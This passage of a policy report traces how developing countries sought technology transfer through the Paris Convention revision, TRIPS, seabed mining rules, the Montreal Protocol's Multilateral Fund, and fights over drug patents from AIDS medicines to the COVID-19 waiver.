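The campaign on patents concerned the Paris Convention of 1883, which requires each member to treat foreign inventors like its own. The convention also limits what a government may do if a patent holder does not "work" the patent, which the developing countries took to mean making the product locally. The government can issue a compulsory licence only after at least three years, and the licence cannot exclude the patent holder from the market. It can cancel the patent only if compulsory licences prove insufficient.

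Developing countries complained that foreign companies patented products in their countries and then imported them at high prices. A non-exclusive licence did little to help, because few local firms would build a factory if the patent holder could undercut them with imports. The developing countries therefore proposed exclusive compulsory licences from 30 months after the grant of a patent, which would shut out even the patent holder. They also wanted the right to cancel an unworked patent after five years without issuing a licence first.

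The Heritage Foundation's *At the U.N., A Mounting War on Patents* (1982), a brief from a conservative American think tank, called this confiscation. It argued that testing a drug for safety could take ten years, so a company might lose its rights before it could sell anything. The proposal excused patent holders who could justify the delay, but it let each government decide what counted as a justification.

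The developing countries came close to succeeding at a conference in Nairobi in the autumn of 1981. On the last day, according to WIPO's *La Propriété industrielle* (1981), they agreed with the Soviet bloc and most of the Western countries on the most controversial questions, including exclusive licences under certain conditions. The United States declared that it could not accept any treaty that allowed such licences. Australia and New Zealand complained because they wanted to be allowed to use them too.

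Further sessions in 1982 and 1984 did not produce a treaty. The conference's rules allowed a qualified majority to adopt a text, but a new version of the convention binds only the countries that accept it. A developing country that joined the new version would still have owed the old version's protection to American patent holders, whose patents were among those that mattered most. The United States could therefore block the revision by staying out, even when most of its allies were ready to agree.

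### Controls at home

By then, the Andean countries had written much of what the G77 was asking for into their own laws. Their Decision 24, of December 1970, required a government agency to approve every technology contract. It prohibited or restricted clauses that banned exports, tied purchases or controlled production, and it kept disputes under national jurisdiction. It also banned royalties from a subsidiary to its parent, on the principle that the parent's reward should appear as taxable profit. Decision 85 later ended patents on medicines.

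The most detailed evidence on results comes from the *Sectoral Study on Technology Imports in the Pharmaceutical Sector* (1982), which the Andean Pact's own board prepared with the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). It covered 346 drug-industry contracts in force between 1975 and 1980. In Peru, royalties of 10 to 20 per cent had been common, but the maximum was now 5 per cent. In Colombia, contracts had typically run for 10 to 15 years, but the new limit was five. The agencies had also removed many of the restrictive clauses.

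However, the cheaper contracts brought in hardly any technology. About 85 per cent of them licensed a trade mark, three included training, and none covered engineering studies. Even the board, which had an interest in defending its policy, put the contribution of imported technology to the industry's development at "virtually zero". Local engineers already knew how to turn active ingredients into tablets, but they did not know how to make most of the ingredients, and none of the contracts provided training in that.

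The controls also did least to reduce the largest cost, the price of imported ingredients and equipment. Decision 24 had called for a system to bring these prices close to world levels. Twelve years later, the Andean countries were still preparing a shared information service on drug and ingredient prices, and subsidiaries were still buying from their parent companies. In Peru, the highest price for a drug could exceed the lowest by 600 per cent.

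Other large developing countries passed similar laws. In the early 1970s Mexico set up a registry that could refuse contracts with excessive payments, export bans or unpaid grant-backs. Brazil had restricted royalties to foreign parent companies since 1962, and its patent office vetted contracts. In 1973 India limited most foreign companies to a 40 per cent stake in their Indian subsidiaries, and both Coca-Cola and IBM left later in the decade rather than comply. India's refusal to grant patents on medicines themselves helped its own drug makers grow, but the effects of most of these laws are hard to separate from those of tariffs, price regulation and local skills.

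Most of the controls did not survive the debt crisis of the 1980s. Governments that could not repay foreign banks needed foreign investors, and they relaxed limits on profits, ownership and licensing to attract them. The tangle of national laws was supposed to make companies want a code, but governments had begun to ease those laws without one. In 1991 Mexico's ambassador, speaking for the G77, conceded that lack of money had outweighed the effect of technology laws (Raghavan 1991), but the group still asked for the code.

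### How intellectual property moved to the trade talks

American companies did want international rules to protect their patents and copyrights. In 1986 Pfizer, IBM and others formed the Intellectual Property Committee, which lobbied at home and recruited industry federations in Europe and Japan. That September governments opened the Uruguay Round of GATT trade talks, and the United States and its allies put intellectual property on the agenda.

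The move of patent negotiations from WIPO to GATT is the clearest example of forum shifting in the record. At WIPO the industrial countries had nothing to offer in exchange for stronger patents, and the treaties had no practical means of enforcement. At GATT they could offer access to their markets and withdraw some of it from countries that broke the rules. Brazil and India led the resistance, arguing that patents belonged at WIPO. According to Raghavan (1989), in *Technology*, the G77's spokesman, Luis Luna of Colombia, called the effort a device to serve rich countries' trade interests in January 1989 and urged governments to finish the UNCTAD code and the Paris revision instead. The European Community's delegate replied that discussing the details of the trade talks at UNCTAD would not be useful. Three months later the developing countries agreed to negotiate substantive standards at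 GATT.

By then, American trade threats had made refusal expensive. In October 1988 the United States imposed duties of 100 per cent on about $39 million of Brazilian goods because Brazil did not patent medicines. It lifted them in 1990, after Brazil promised a new law. A 1988 trade act also required the US government to list countries with weak intellectual property protection each year, as a step towards sanctions, and the first list included Brazil, India and Mexico. In 1991 Mexico passed a stronger patent law that also abolished the country's controls on technology contracts. In 1992 the United States withdrew duty-free treatment from about $60 million of Indian exports.

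The round also offered developing countries real gains, as rich countries promised to phase out their quotas on textiles and clothing over ten years and to reduce some farm subsidies. Developing countries hoped that common rules and a tribunal would protect them from further unilateral threats. Governments also had to accept the results as a single package. A country that rejected the intellectual property agreement could not join the new World Trade Organization (WTO), and would have lost its guaranteed access to the largest markets once the governments of those markets left the old GATT. The G77 could not use its majority because there would be no vote on the package. Coercion only partly explains the result, because many of these governments had already decided that strict controls were keeping investors away.

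### What TRIPS required

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), signed in April 1994 as part of the package, set minimum standards for every WTO member. Members must offer patents on products and processes in all fields of technology, including medicines, for at least 20 years from the date of application. The agreement also covers copyright, trade marks and trade secrets, and it requires courts and customs services to enforce these rights. Developing countries had until 2000 to comply, and until 2005 to extend patents to types of product they had previously excluded. The least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states, originally had until 2006, but repeated extensions have postponed most of their obligations until July 2034.

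TRIPS also decided the main questions left over from the two earlier negotiations. Governments may still issue compulsory licences, a right that the Doha Declaration of 2001 reaffirmed for public health, but the licences must be non-exclusive. The agreement also lets governments act against abusive licensing terms, such as exclusive grant-backs, if the terms have an "adverse effect on competition". UNCTAD's *Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1995) concluded that this ended the long argument over the two tests, and the organisation's secretary-general recommended that governments formally suspend work on the code.

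The developing countries obtained some wording on technology transfer. One of the agreement's stated objectives is that intellectual property protection should contribute to "the transfer and dissemination of technology". Article 66.2 obliges developed countries to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries. But it sets no amount and does not define technology transfer, so a government can comply by offering almost any incentive, whether or not a company takes it up. Since 2003 developed countries have had to report on their incentives every year, but without a definition each government decides what to count. The vague wording makes the obligation harder to enforce than a patent, whose holder can go to court over a particular product.

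## Technology transfer for seabed mining and the ozone layer

Two other treaties went further on technology transfer than TRIPS later did. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 required companies that mined the deep seabed to sell their technology to an international competitor. Governments cancelled this duty in 1994, before any company had transferred technology under it. Members of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, set up a fund in 1990 to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals, though the protocol did not require companies to sell their technology. The fund had paid out $3.9 billion by 2025 and is still running.

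### The common heritage of mankind

Parts of the Pacific floor, four to six kilometres down, are covered with potato-sized nodules that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. In the 1960s mining companies began to think they could bring them up. Under the freedom of the high seas, the metal would have gone to whoever got there first, as the best satellite positions did. On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the seabed beyond national limits should be the "common heritage of mankind". The General Assembly endorsed the principle in 1970 by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions.

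The principle means that no state or company can own any part of the international seabed, and that those who mine it must share the proceeds, with particular regard to the needs of developing countries. Part XI of the 1982 Convention created an International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, to issue mining contracts. It also provided for the Enterprise, an international mining company that the Authority would own. An applicant for a contract had to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value, and the Authority would reserve one of them for the Enterprise or a developing country.

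The Enterprise would then have had a site but no machines. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, offered to help with finance and technology if private companies could mine alongside the Enterprise. The conference turned this offer into article 5 of the Convention's Annex III. In the text published by IMOA, a Philippine maritime institute, every contractor had to promise to make its technology available to the Enterprise "whenever the Authority so requests", on "fair and reasonable commercial terms". The Enterprise could invoke this promise only if it could not buy equivalent technology on the open market.

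Suppose a consortium collected nodules with a vehicle of its own design and raised them with a pump licensed from another manufacturer. If the Enterprise could not buy a comparable vehicle, the consortium would have had to license the design to the Enterprise and train its staff. If the pump was not on general sale, the consortium could have used it only with the maker's written assurance that the Enterprise could get it on similar terms. A developing country mining a reserved site could have claimed the same treatment. These duties were to end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

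### How the duty disappeared

President Reagan's administration, which took office late in the negotiations, objected to the compulsory transfer of private technology, to limits on seabed production, and to a voting system that gave the United States no assured influence. The conference adopted the Convention anyway, on 30 April 1982, by 130 votes to 4 with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it and did not sign. Britain and West Germany did not sign either, while France and Japan signed but put off ratification.

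The companies had a reasonable complaint, since they would have had to equip a rival owned by their own regulator. But article 5 required the Enterprise to pay, and covered only technology the Enterprise could not get elsewhere. The United States could also refuse these terms because its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 allowed it to license its own companies. Several of its allies passed similar laws.

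Falling metal prices then made seabed mining unattractive to everyone. By November 1993 sixty states had ratified the Convention, enough to bring it into force a year later, but Iceland was the only Western industrial country among them. Developing countries were about to be left with an Authority that had hardly any members able to fund it or mine the seabed. After four years of talks, the General Assembly adopted a second treaty on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994) was meant "to facilitate universal participation", according to its preamble. It prevails over Part XI where the two conflict.

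Under the Agreement, the technology-transfer rules in Annex III, article 5 "shall not apply". Under the replacement provisions, reproduced in ChanRobles Virtual Law Library's *Transfer of Technology*, the Enterprise and developing countries are to seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they cannot get it, the Authority may ask contractors and their governments to cooperate, but no one is required to sell. The Agreement also dropped the production limits and the governments' duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine, and it guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined.

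Germany, Britain and Japan soon joined the Convention. The United States signed the Agreement, but its Senate has never approved the Convention, so developing countries gave up the duty without gaining its strongest opponent as a member. India and China had meanwhile started their own seabed programmes and later obtained exploration contracts from the Authority, while the Enterprise has never mined anything.

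### American licences outside the Authority

The reserved sites survived, but companies from rich countries have found a way to use them. The Metals Company, a Canadian company, obtained exploration contracts for reserved areas in the Pacific under the sponsorship of Nauru and Tonga. In April 2025, while the Authority was still negotiating its rules for commercial mining, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 act. The company then applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the act. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, objected that only the Authority may license mining on the international seabed, and that this rule binds even countries outside the Convention. The US government disagrees and treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas.

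NOAA has moved several applications forward in 2026. In June it found one from a second company, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., to be in "substantial compliance" (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). It later certified The Metals Company's exploration application, the first such step since Trump returned to office. Two conservation groups, including the Center for Biological Diversity, sued on 30 September, complaining that the agency had not let the public see the supporting documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The Metals Company expects NOAA to decide by mid-December on an exploration licence and a permit for commercial mining (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision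 Next Month*, 2026).

In November the US government also awarded its first exploration leases for seabed minerals in American federal waters. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a company had bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres. The Authority has no jurisdiction over those waters. On the international seabed, however, a company with only an American permit would be taking minerals that the Convention reserves for everyone, and it would owe the Authority no royalties. Its legal title to the minerals would be weak, because the Convention forbids members to recognise such claims, and a smelter in a member country might hesitate to buy the ore.

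### Why India and China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic gases that cooled refrigerators, expanded insulating foam and cleaned circuit boards. They also drift to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person had a ten-year grace period, during which their use could rise to that limit.

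India and China, with more than a third of the world's people, did not initially join the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries had caused nearly all the damage, and the two governments did not see why their citizens, who were just starting to buy refrigerators in large numbers, should pay more for them. Both countries already made CFCs, but a few Western chemical companies controlled the main substitutes.

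The absence of China and India worried the treaty's supporters because of how much of the ozone-depleting chemicals the two countries might later use. A January 1988 cable from the U.S. Department of State to its embassies in Beijing and New Delhi, *Montreal Protocol on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1988), described their use as "relatively low" but their potential use as "substantial". If both had reached 0.3 kilograms per person, the limit they would have had under the treaty, they would have used nearly 600,000 tonnes a year, about half of world production in the mid-1980s. Outside the treaty, that limit would not have applied to them.

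The cable suggested arguments for diplomats to use, including a warning that members would ban imports of CFCs, and of products containing them, from countries that stayed out. This threat was serious for countries that depended on exporting refrigerators or electronics, but less so for India and China, whose manufacturers had enormous markets at home.

### What London gave them

The two countries wanted money and technology in return. India sought $1 billion and "mandatory" technology transfer, according to an opinion article in The Hindu. The United States opposed a new fund until June 1990, two weeks before the members met in London. The White House chief of staff, Sununu (1990), announced the change and stressed that the fund must not set a precedent. He said the fund was justified because scientists understood the cause of the damage, the proposed measures would work, and the cost was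 "reasonable and predictable".

At the London meeting, governments agreed to end almost all use of CFCs by 2000, with ten more years for developing countries. They also approved a three-year fund of $160 million, which could rise to as much as $240 million as more countries joined. Negotiators had calculated the increase with India and China in mind. Time's *Letting the Earth Breathe Easier* reported that both countries had now agreed to sign.

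India did not get mandatory transfer, which would have required companies to sell their technology. Instead, a new article 10A committed each member to take "every practicable step" to see that the best available substitutes reached developing countries under "fair and most favourable conditions". India also wanted its obligations to depend on what it received, and it largely got this. Its environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, explained the position to parliament that August (Rajya Sabha, *Agreement for sharing knowledge to Prevent Depletion of Ozone Layer*, 1990). The amended treaty acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" the money and the technology. A country that cannot comply because it has received too little of either may notify the other members, and nobody can start proceedings against it while they decide what to do. India and China therefore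 kept some of their leverage after they joined, China in 1991 and India in 1992.

### How the Multilateral Fund works

The Multilateral Fund pays "incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of giving up a controlled chemical. It can pay for a refrigerator factory to replace its foam machinery and retrain its staff, but not to expand. Eligible costs also include patents, designs, royalties and equipment that a company has to scrap early. Industrial countries contribute according to the UN's scale of dues, and no country pays more than 22 per cent of the total.

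The Fund's executive committee gives neither rich nor poor countries control, unlike the World Bank or the General Assembly. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee for the Interim Multilateral Fund*, it has seven members from developing countries and seven from the rest, and the chair alternates between the two groups each year. If the committee tries and fails to reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority within each group. With all 14 members voting, that means ten votes, including at least four from each group. A proposal for stricter limits on grants would therefore fail if only the seven donors and three recipients supported it, even though it had ten votes. The recipients also couldn't award themselves money against the donors' wishes.

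The donors had wanted more control. The Bush administration proposed that the World Bank run the Fund, but the Bank became only one of the agencies that carry out projects for the committee. In 1992 some Western governments tried to merge the Fund into the Global Environment Facility, a separate body in which the World Bank had a leading role. France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were then behind on their payments, according to India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. Developing countries resisted the merger, and the Fund became permanent.

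The Multilateral Fund's budgets appear in *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), a report by the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. The Ozone Secretariat has published the latest figure, which the treaty's members agreed on in Kigali in November 2026.

| Period | New contributions (US$ million) | Carried over, with interest (US$ million) | Total (US$ million) |
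|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 240 | – | 240 |
| 1994–1996 | 455 | 55 | 510 |
| 2009–2011 | 400 | 90 | 490 |
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
| 2024–2026 | 526 | 439 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

The figures are not adjusted for inflation. The first $240 million would be worth well over $500 million today, so the new contributions for 2027–2029 are smaller in real terms than the Fund's first ones. They also have to cover more, because in 2016 governments extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases.

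By November the technical panel estimated the need for 2027–2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The agreed budget covers 41 to 57 per cent of that. The Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate, but many delegates disagreed, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). Part of the explanation is that the Fund had not spent the money it already had, which gives donors an easy reason to contribute less. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had complained about the unspent money a year earlier in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025).

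### What the money achieved

The Multilateral Fund's own report, *Pioneering environmental change*, states that donors had pledged $5.14 billion by 2025, of which the committee had approved $4.49 billion for projects and disbursed $3.90 billion. The projects, in 144 countries, had phased out 510,094 "ODP tonnes" of production and consumption. This unit weights each chemical by the damage it does to ozone, so a tonne of the most common CFCs counts as about one. Dividing disbursements by tonnes gives roughly $7,600 a tonne, which somewhat overstates the cost because part of the money went on HFCs.

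Developing countries had to freeze their use of CFCs in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010, and they have officially done so. Worldwide, the treaty's members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The Fund was only partly responsible. The trade ban also pushed countries to convert, as did multinational manufacturers that no longer wanted to make two versions of a product. Compliance has not been perfect. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the discovery.

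The Fund also paid chemical companies to close plants. In late 1999 it awarded India $82 million over ten years to end CFC production, a third of the $250 million India had requested, according to Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000). Four Indian producers were to share the money and were expected to spend it on developing alternatives.

### Companies that would not sell

Those producers had trouble buying the most important alternative, HFC-134a, which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners. Large companies such as DuPont in the United States and ICI in Britain had a long lead in making it. *A case of myopia?*, an article critical of the treaty in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reports that one Indian company was quoted $25 million for the technology, although estimates put its real cost at no more than $8 million. Another Indian group found that manufacturers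 would provide their know-how only in return for a majority stake in the Indian business, according to India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money*. Both reports give only the buyers' side, and the cost estimates may leave out spending on failed research.

Sources disagree on whether the Fund would have paid. Down To Earth's *The gas game* says that it refused to cover patents and royalties. But the official list of eligible costs includes both, and *Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund*, a paper from the American climate think tank C2ES, adds that several of the committee's guidelines allowed for licence fees. Both accounts may be partly right. The Fund could pay a royalty, but the committee did not have to accept the owner's asking price and could not force an owner to sell.

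Many manufacturers in developing countries turned instead to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which were cheaper and do less harm to ozone. The treaty later restricted HCFCs too, and developing countries must end almost all use of them by 2030. Some factories have therefore had to convert twice, and the Fund has had to pay again.

*Cooling India with Less Warming* (2014), published by IGSD, a Washington institute that advises on the treaty, takes a more favourable view. It finds that patents have not historically prevented developing countries from expanding their production of chemicals. This is true over the long run. SRF, one of the Indian companies paid to stop making CFCs, eventually developed its own process for HFC-134a, but this was not technology transfer because SRF had to reinvent the process itself.

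### Why the ozone treaty delivered more

In both cases a few companies held the most valuable know-how. Four international consortia, all with American members, had done much of the early work on nodule mining, and DuPont and ICI were in a similar position with HFC-134a. So the number of owners cannot explain why one treaty led to far more technology transfer than the other.

The difference in bargaining power explains more. American companies could mine the seabed, at some legal risk, whether or not India or Nigeria agreed, and developing countries needed the industrial states in the Authority more than those states needed the Authority. On ozone, the industrial states needed the developing countries. American and European consumers could give up CFCs and still lose much of the benefit if a billion Chinese bought CFC refrigerators. India and China were also at risk from a thinner ozone layer,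 but they could credibly wait, since they were poor and had contributed little to the problem.

The form of the promise also mattered. Annex III, article 5, like the UNCTAD code, imposed obligations on the owners of technology, whose governments could protect them by not joining. The Montreal Protocol imposed no such obligations on owners and instead paid the buyers. It also used compulsion, but its trade ban applied to countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

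Within the ozone programme, the number of owners affected access to technology. A refrigerator factory could often choose between equipment suppliers, and some alternatives were free. In 1992 Greenpeace promoted a refrigerator cooled by hydrocarbons, which it deliberately left unpatented, and Chinese manufacturers adopted it. Electronics companies such as Northern Telecom of Canada shared methods of cleaning circuit boards without CFCs, and lost little by doing so because they did not sell solvents. The reported refusals concerned the chemicals themselves. A few companies owned that technology, and sharing it would have created competitors in their main business. Funding could not secure a transfer unless the owner was willing to sell.

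Small countries had no comparable leverage, but they benefited from a fund that India and China had made necessary. The countries that use the least of these chemicals have received $350 million in approved funding, compared with $3.71 billion for the others, because the funding formula is based on how much each country has to phase out.

DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls the treaty's record "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular". The American government had tried to keep the Fund from setting a precedent, and at American insistence the London text says that the Fund is "without prejudice" to future arrangements on other environmental problems. Later funds have borrowed its balanced voting, but their donors have seldom had so direct an interest in whether the recipients could comply. A fund to build AI capacity in developing countries would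 need donors with such an interest.

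## Drug patents and access to medicines

Before the Uruguay Round, 40 countries granted no patents on medicines (Weber and Mills, 2010, *A one-time-only combination*). The resulting TRIPS agreement required all but the poorest WTO members to grant them, and a country that refused risked higher tariffs on its exports.

The AIDS epidemic made the harm from this obligation obvious. In 2001 developing countries won a declaration in Doha, Qatar, that confirmed their right to override drug patents. During the COVID-19 pandemic they asked for much more but got very little of it.

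### The price of AIDS treatment

From 1996 doctors in rich countries treated HIV with a combination of three antiretroviral drugs. These suppress the virus without removing it, so patients take them for life. A year's supply cost $10,000 to $15,000. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered such a combination to the medical aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) for $350 a year and to governments for $600. According to MSF's *AIDS Triple Therapy for Less than $1 a Day* (2001), the same drugs cost about $10,400 in the United States. Senegal was paying $1,008 to $1,821 for treatment under a discount scheme that five large drug companies had agreed with the UN.

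Cipla could make the drugs legally because India still patented only the processes for making medicines, not the medicines themselves. Other Indian companies soon undercut it. By 2003 the lowest generic price was $201, against $727 from the original makers, according to an MSF price chart republished by Act Up-Paris (2003). The Global Fund, which was set up in 2002 and pays for much of the treatment in poor countries, gives later prices in its *Results Report 2025* (2025).

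| Year and seller | Price per patient per year | Patients treated for $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2001, US price | $10,400 | 96 |
| 2001, Cipla's offer to MSF | $350 | 2,857 |
| 2003, lowest Indian price | $201 | 4,975 |
| 2018, Global Fund | $75 | 13,333 |
| 2025, lowest Global Fund price | $35 | 28,571 |

The prices cover drugs only, and the combinations have changed over time.

Cheap drugs were slow to reach patients. In July 2002, more than a year after Cipla's offer, WHO's *3 million HIV/AIDS sufferers could receive anti-retroviral therapy by 2005* (2002) estimated that nearly six million people in developing countries needed the drugs and only 230,000 were receiving them. Half of those on treatment lived in Brazil and fewer than 50,000 in Africa. The drug industry argued that the main obstacle was a lack of clinics and health workers, and these figures partly support that argument.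 But price determined whether anyone would try to build the clinics. Drugs for six million people would have cost about $62 billion a year at the American price and $2.1 billion at Cipla's.

Donors then paid for treatment on a large scale, mainly through the Global Fund and PEPFAR, an American programme that began in 2003. AVAC's *A Target That Worked* reports that the number of people on treatment rose from 400,000 in 2003 to three million in 2007. By the end of 2025 it was 32.1 million worldwide, or 78 per cent of everyone living with HIV, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026). International funding for the AIDS response fell by 18 per cent in 2025.

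### The lawsuit against South Africa

In 1997 South Africa, which had one of the world's highest rates of HIV infection, passed a law to make medicines cheaper, partly by allowing parallel imports, in which a country buys a patented drug wherever the manufacturer sells it for less. The South African industry association and a group of mostly multinational drug companies sued the government in 1998, arguing that the law violated TRIPS and the country's constitution. The US government also pressed South Africa to change the law.

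African governments now had allies outside the usual diplomatic blocs. The Treatment Action Campaign, a South African group led by people living with HIV, organised marches and later joined the court case. MSF and Oxfam publicised the dispute in the companies' home countries. In 1999 the American group ACT UP disrupted campaign events held by Vice-President Al Gore, and in May 2000 President Clinton ordered officials to stop opposing African laws that improved access to AIDS drugs. India had companies that could manufacture generic drugs, and Brazil was already making its own generics and giving them to patients free of charge. Brazil had cut AIDS deaths by about half, which made it harder to claim that treatment could work only in rich countries.

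The companies withdrew the lawsuit in April 2001, facing the prospect of defending their prices in open court. Two months later the United States dropped a WTO complaint against Brazil, whose law allowed compulsory licences when a patent holder did not manufacture locally. Both cases ended before a tribunal had ruled on what TRIPS allowed, so African governments asked the WTO's members to settle the question.

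### What the Doha Declaration changed

When ministers met in Doha in November 2001, the United States and the European Union wanted to launch a new round of trade talks. An attempt in Seattle two years earlier had collapsed, and a new round required consensus, so developing countries had leverage because they could withhold their agreement. Lewis, writing for the science news site SciDev.Net, reported that delegates agreed on the medicines text after an all-night session, and that failure to agree had threatened the outcome of the whole meeting. A law journal article, *The Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health*, credits the developing countries with holding their coalition together throughout the talks.

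The United States had also weakened its own case that autumn by threatening to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin after someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. The attacks killed five people, while AIDS was killing more than a million Africans a year.

The WTO's *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001) centres on the statement that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent Members from taking measures to protect public health". Each country may issue compulsory licences on grounds it chooses. It may also decide what counts as a national emergency, during which it can issue a licence without first negotiating with the patent holder. Countries may set their own rules on parallel imports, the practice at issue in South Africa. The declaration exempted the poorest countries from granting or enforcing drug patents until 2016,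 and WTO members have since extended the exemption to 2033.

Apart from this last exemption, the declaration mostly confirmed rights that were in TRIPS. The ministers also repeated their commitment to the agreement and recognised that patents are important for developing new medicines. But a government that bought generics could now point to a text that every WTO member had accepted, which made a successful complaint against it much less likely. Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues (2026), in *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines*, found 46 occasions between 2004 and 2009 when governments invoked the exemption, 34 of them for HIV drugs.

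They also looked for every compulsory licence on a medicine that a government issued, announced or was asked for between 2001 and 2024. They found 149 cases, of which 91 ended in a licence. The total understates the effect of compulsory licensing, because a company may cut its price when a government threatens to issue a licence. Rich countries accounted for 15 per cent of cases in the decade to 2014 and 54 per cent in the next decade. Their cases often involved expensive drugs for cancer and rare diseases.

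Developing countries had reason to be more cautious. After Thailand issued a licence for an HIV drug made by Abbott Laboratories, the company refused to launch several newer medicines there, and the US government moved Thailand to a more serious category on its annual intellectual property list. A South Centre paper, *TRIPS Flexibilities and Access to Medicines* (2022), attributes governments' general reluctance to issue licences to pressure through this list. The Doha Declaration protected governments against losing a case at the WTO, but not against companies or trading partners that retaliated in other ways.

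### Exporting under a compulsory licence

A compulsory licence is of little use to a country with no factory able to make the drug. TRIPS required production under such a licence to be "predominantly" for the domestic market, so a foreign generic company could not produce mainly for export. Ministers in Doha asked for a solution by the end of 2002, but WTO members did not agree on one until 30 August 2003.

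The importing country first notifies the WTO of the drug's name and the quantity it expects to need. Unless it is among the poorest, it must also show that it cannot make enough of the drug itself. If the drug is patented there, the importing country normally issues its own compulsory licence. The manufacturer then needs a licence from the government of the country where it will make the drug, and usually has to ask the patent holder for permission first. That licence covers only the quantity the importer needs. The manufacturer must mark the product so that traders cannot resell it unnoticed in richer markets, and must pay the patent holder a royalty. Finally, the exporting government also notifies the WTO.

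Only one export programme has ever gone through all these steps. Canada passed a law to implement the system in May 2004, and that December the Canadian company Apotex agreed to make a three-in-one HIV pill. The law also required the government to put the pill on a list of eligible drugs, which took about eight months, and the Canadian regulator to approve it, which took another six. By mid-2006 Apotex had an approved product but no buyer. Rwanda notified the WTO in July 2007, with help from the Clinton Foundation.

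Apotex also had to approach four patent holders. The informal talks failed after about six months, but the government granted a compulsory licence 15 days after Apotex applied in September 2007. Nearly seven million tablets left for Rwanda a year later, and a second shipment followed in September 2009. The licence covered 15.6 million tablets, according to *Canadian Experience with Compulsory Licensing under the Canadian Access to Medicines Regime* (Schouten, 2021). At two a day, they would treat about 21,000 people for a year.

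Apotex said it would not use the system again unless the government simplified it. One of its representatives complained that "we are asking the developing world to navigate the First World's legal nightmare". The Canadian government replied that the process worked quickly once an importing country had come forward. The dates support the government on this point, since more than a year of the delay came from the lack of a buyer. But the rules had made buyers scarce. MSF approached several countries, which said they did not want to identify themselves publicly because of pressure from drug companies and the World Bank.

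This licence also made it hard for Apotex to recover its costs, because it covered a fixed amount for one country, whereas generic companies normally sell to many. Apotex sold the pills for the cost of their ingredients to compete with Indian companies, which could still export older HIV drugs without a special licence. Because AIDS patients had this other source of drugs, the system's failure harmed them less than its record suggests.

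A harder test came in 2021, when Bolivia notified the WTO that it wanted 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine from Biolyse, a small Canadian company. A Bolivian official told Canadian legislators, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the two sides had agreed on a price and lacked only the licence. Canada never put the vaccine on its list of eligible drugs. Even with a licence, Biolyse would have had to work out how to make the vaccine without Johnson & Johnson's help.

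### The COVID-19 waiver

In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that WTO members suspend much of TRIPS for anything used to prevent or treat COVID-19, until most of the world's population had immunity. The proposal covered patents, copyright, industrial designs and confidential business information. Such a waiver frees governments from their obligations to one another but does not cancel any company's patents, so each government still has to change its own law.

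The sponsors were responding to a shortage of vaccines. Rich countries with 13 per cent of the world's population had already reserved 51 per cent of the expected supply, according to *From Necessity to Flexibility*, an article on the negotiations. By December 2021, fewer than 6 per cent of people in low-income countries were fully vaccinated.

Sixty-five governments eventually co-sponsored the waiver proposal, and more than 100 supported it, according to South Centre's *TRIPS Waiver* (2022). A three-quarters majority of WTO members, then 123 of 164, can approve a waiver, but in practice the WTO decides by consensus, so a few opponents were enough to block it. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland objected. In May 2021 the sponsors narrowed the text and offered to limit the waiver to an initial three years. The United States backed a waiver for vaccines that month, then negotiated a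 compromise with the EU, India and South Africa.

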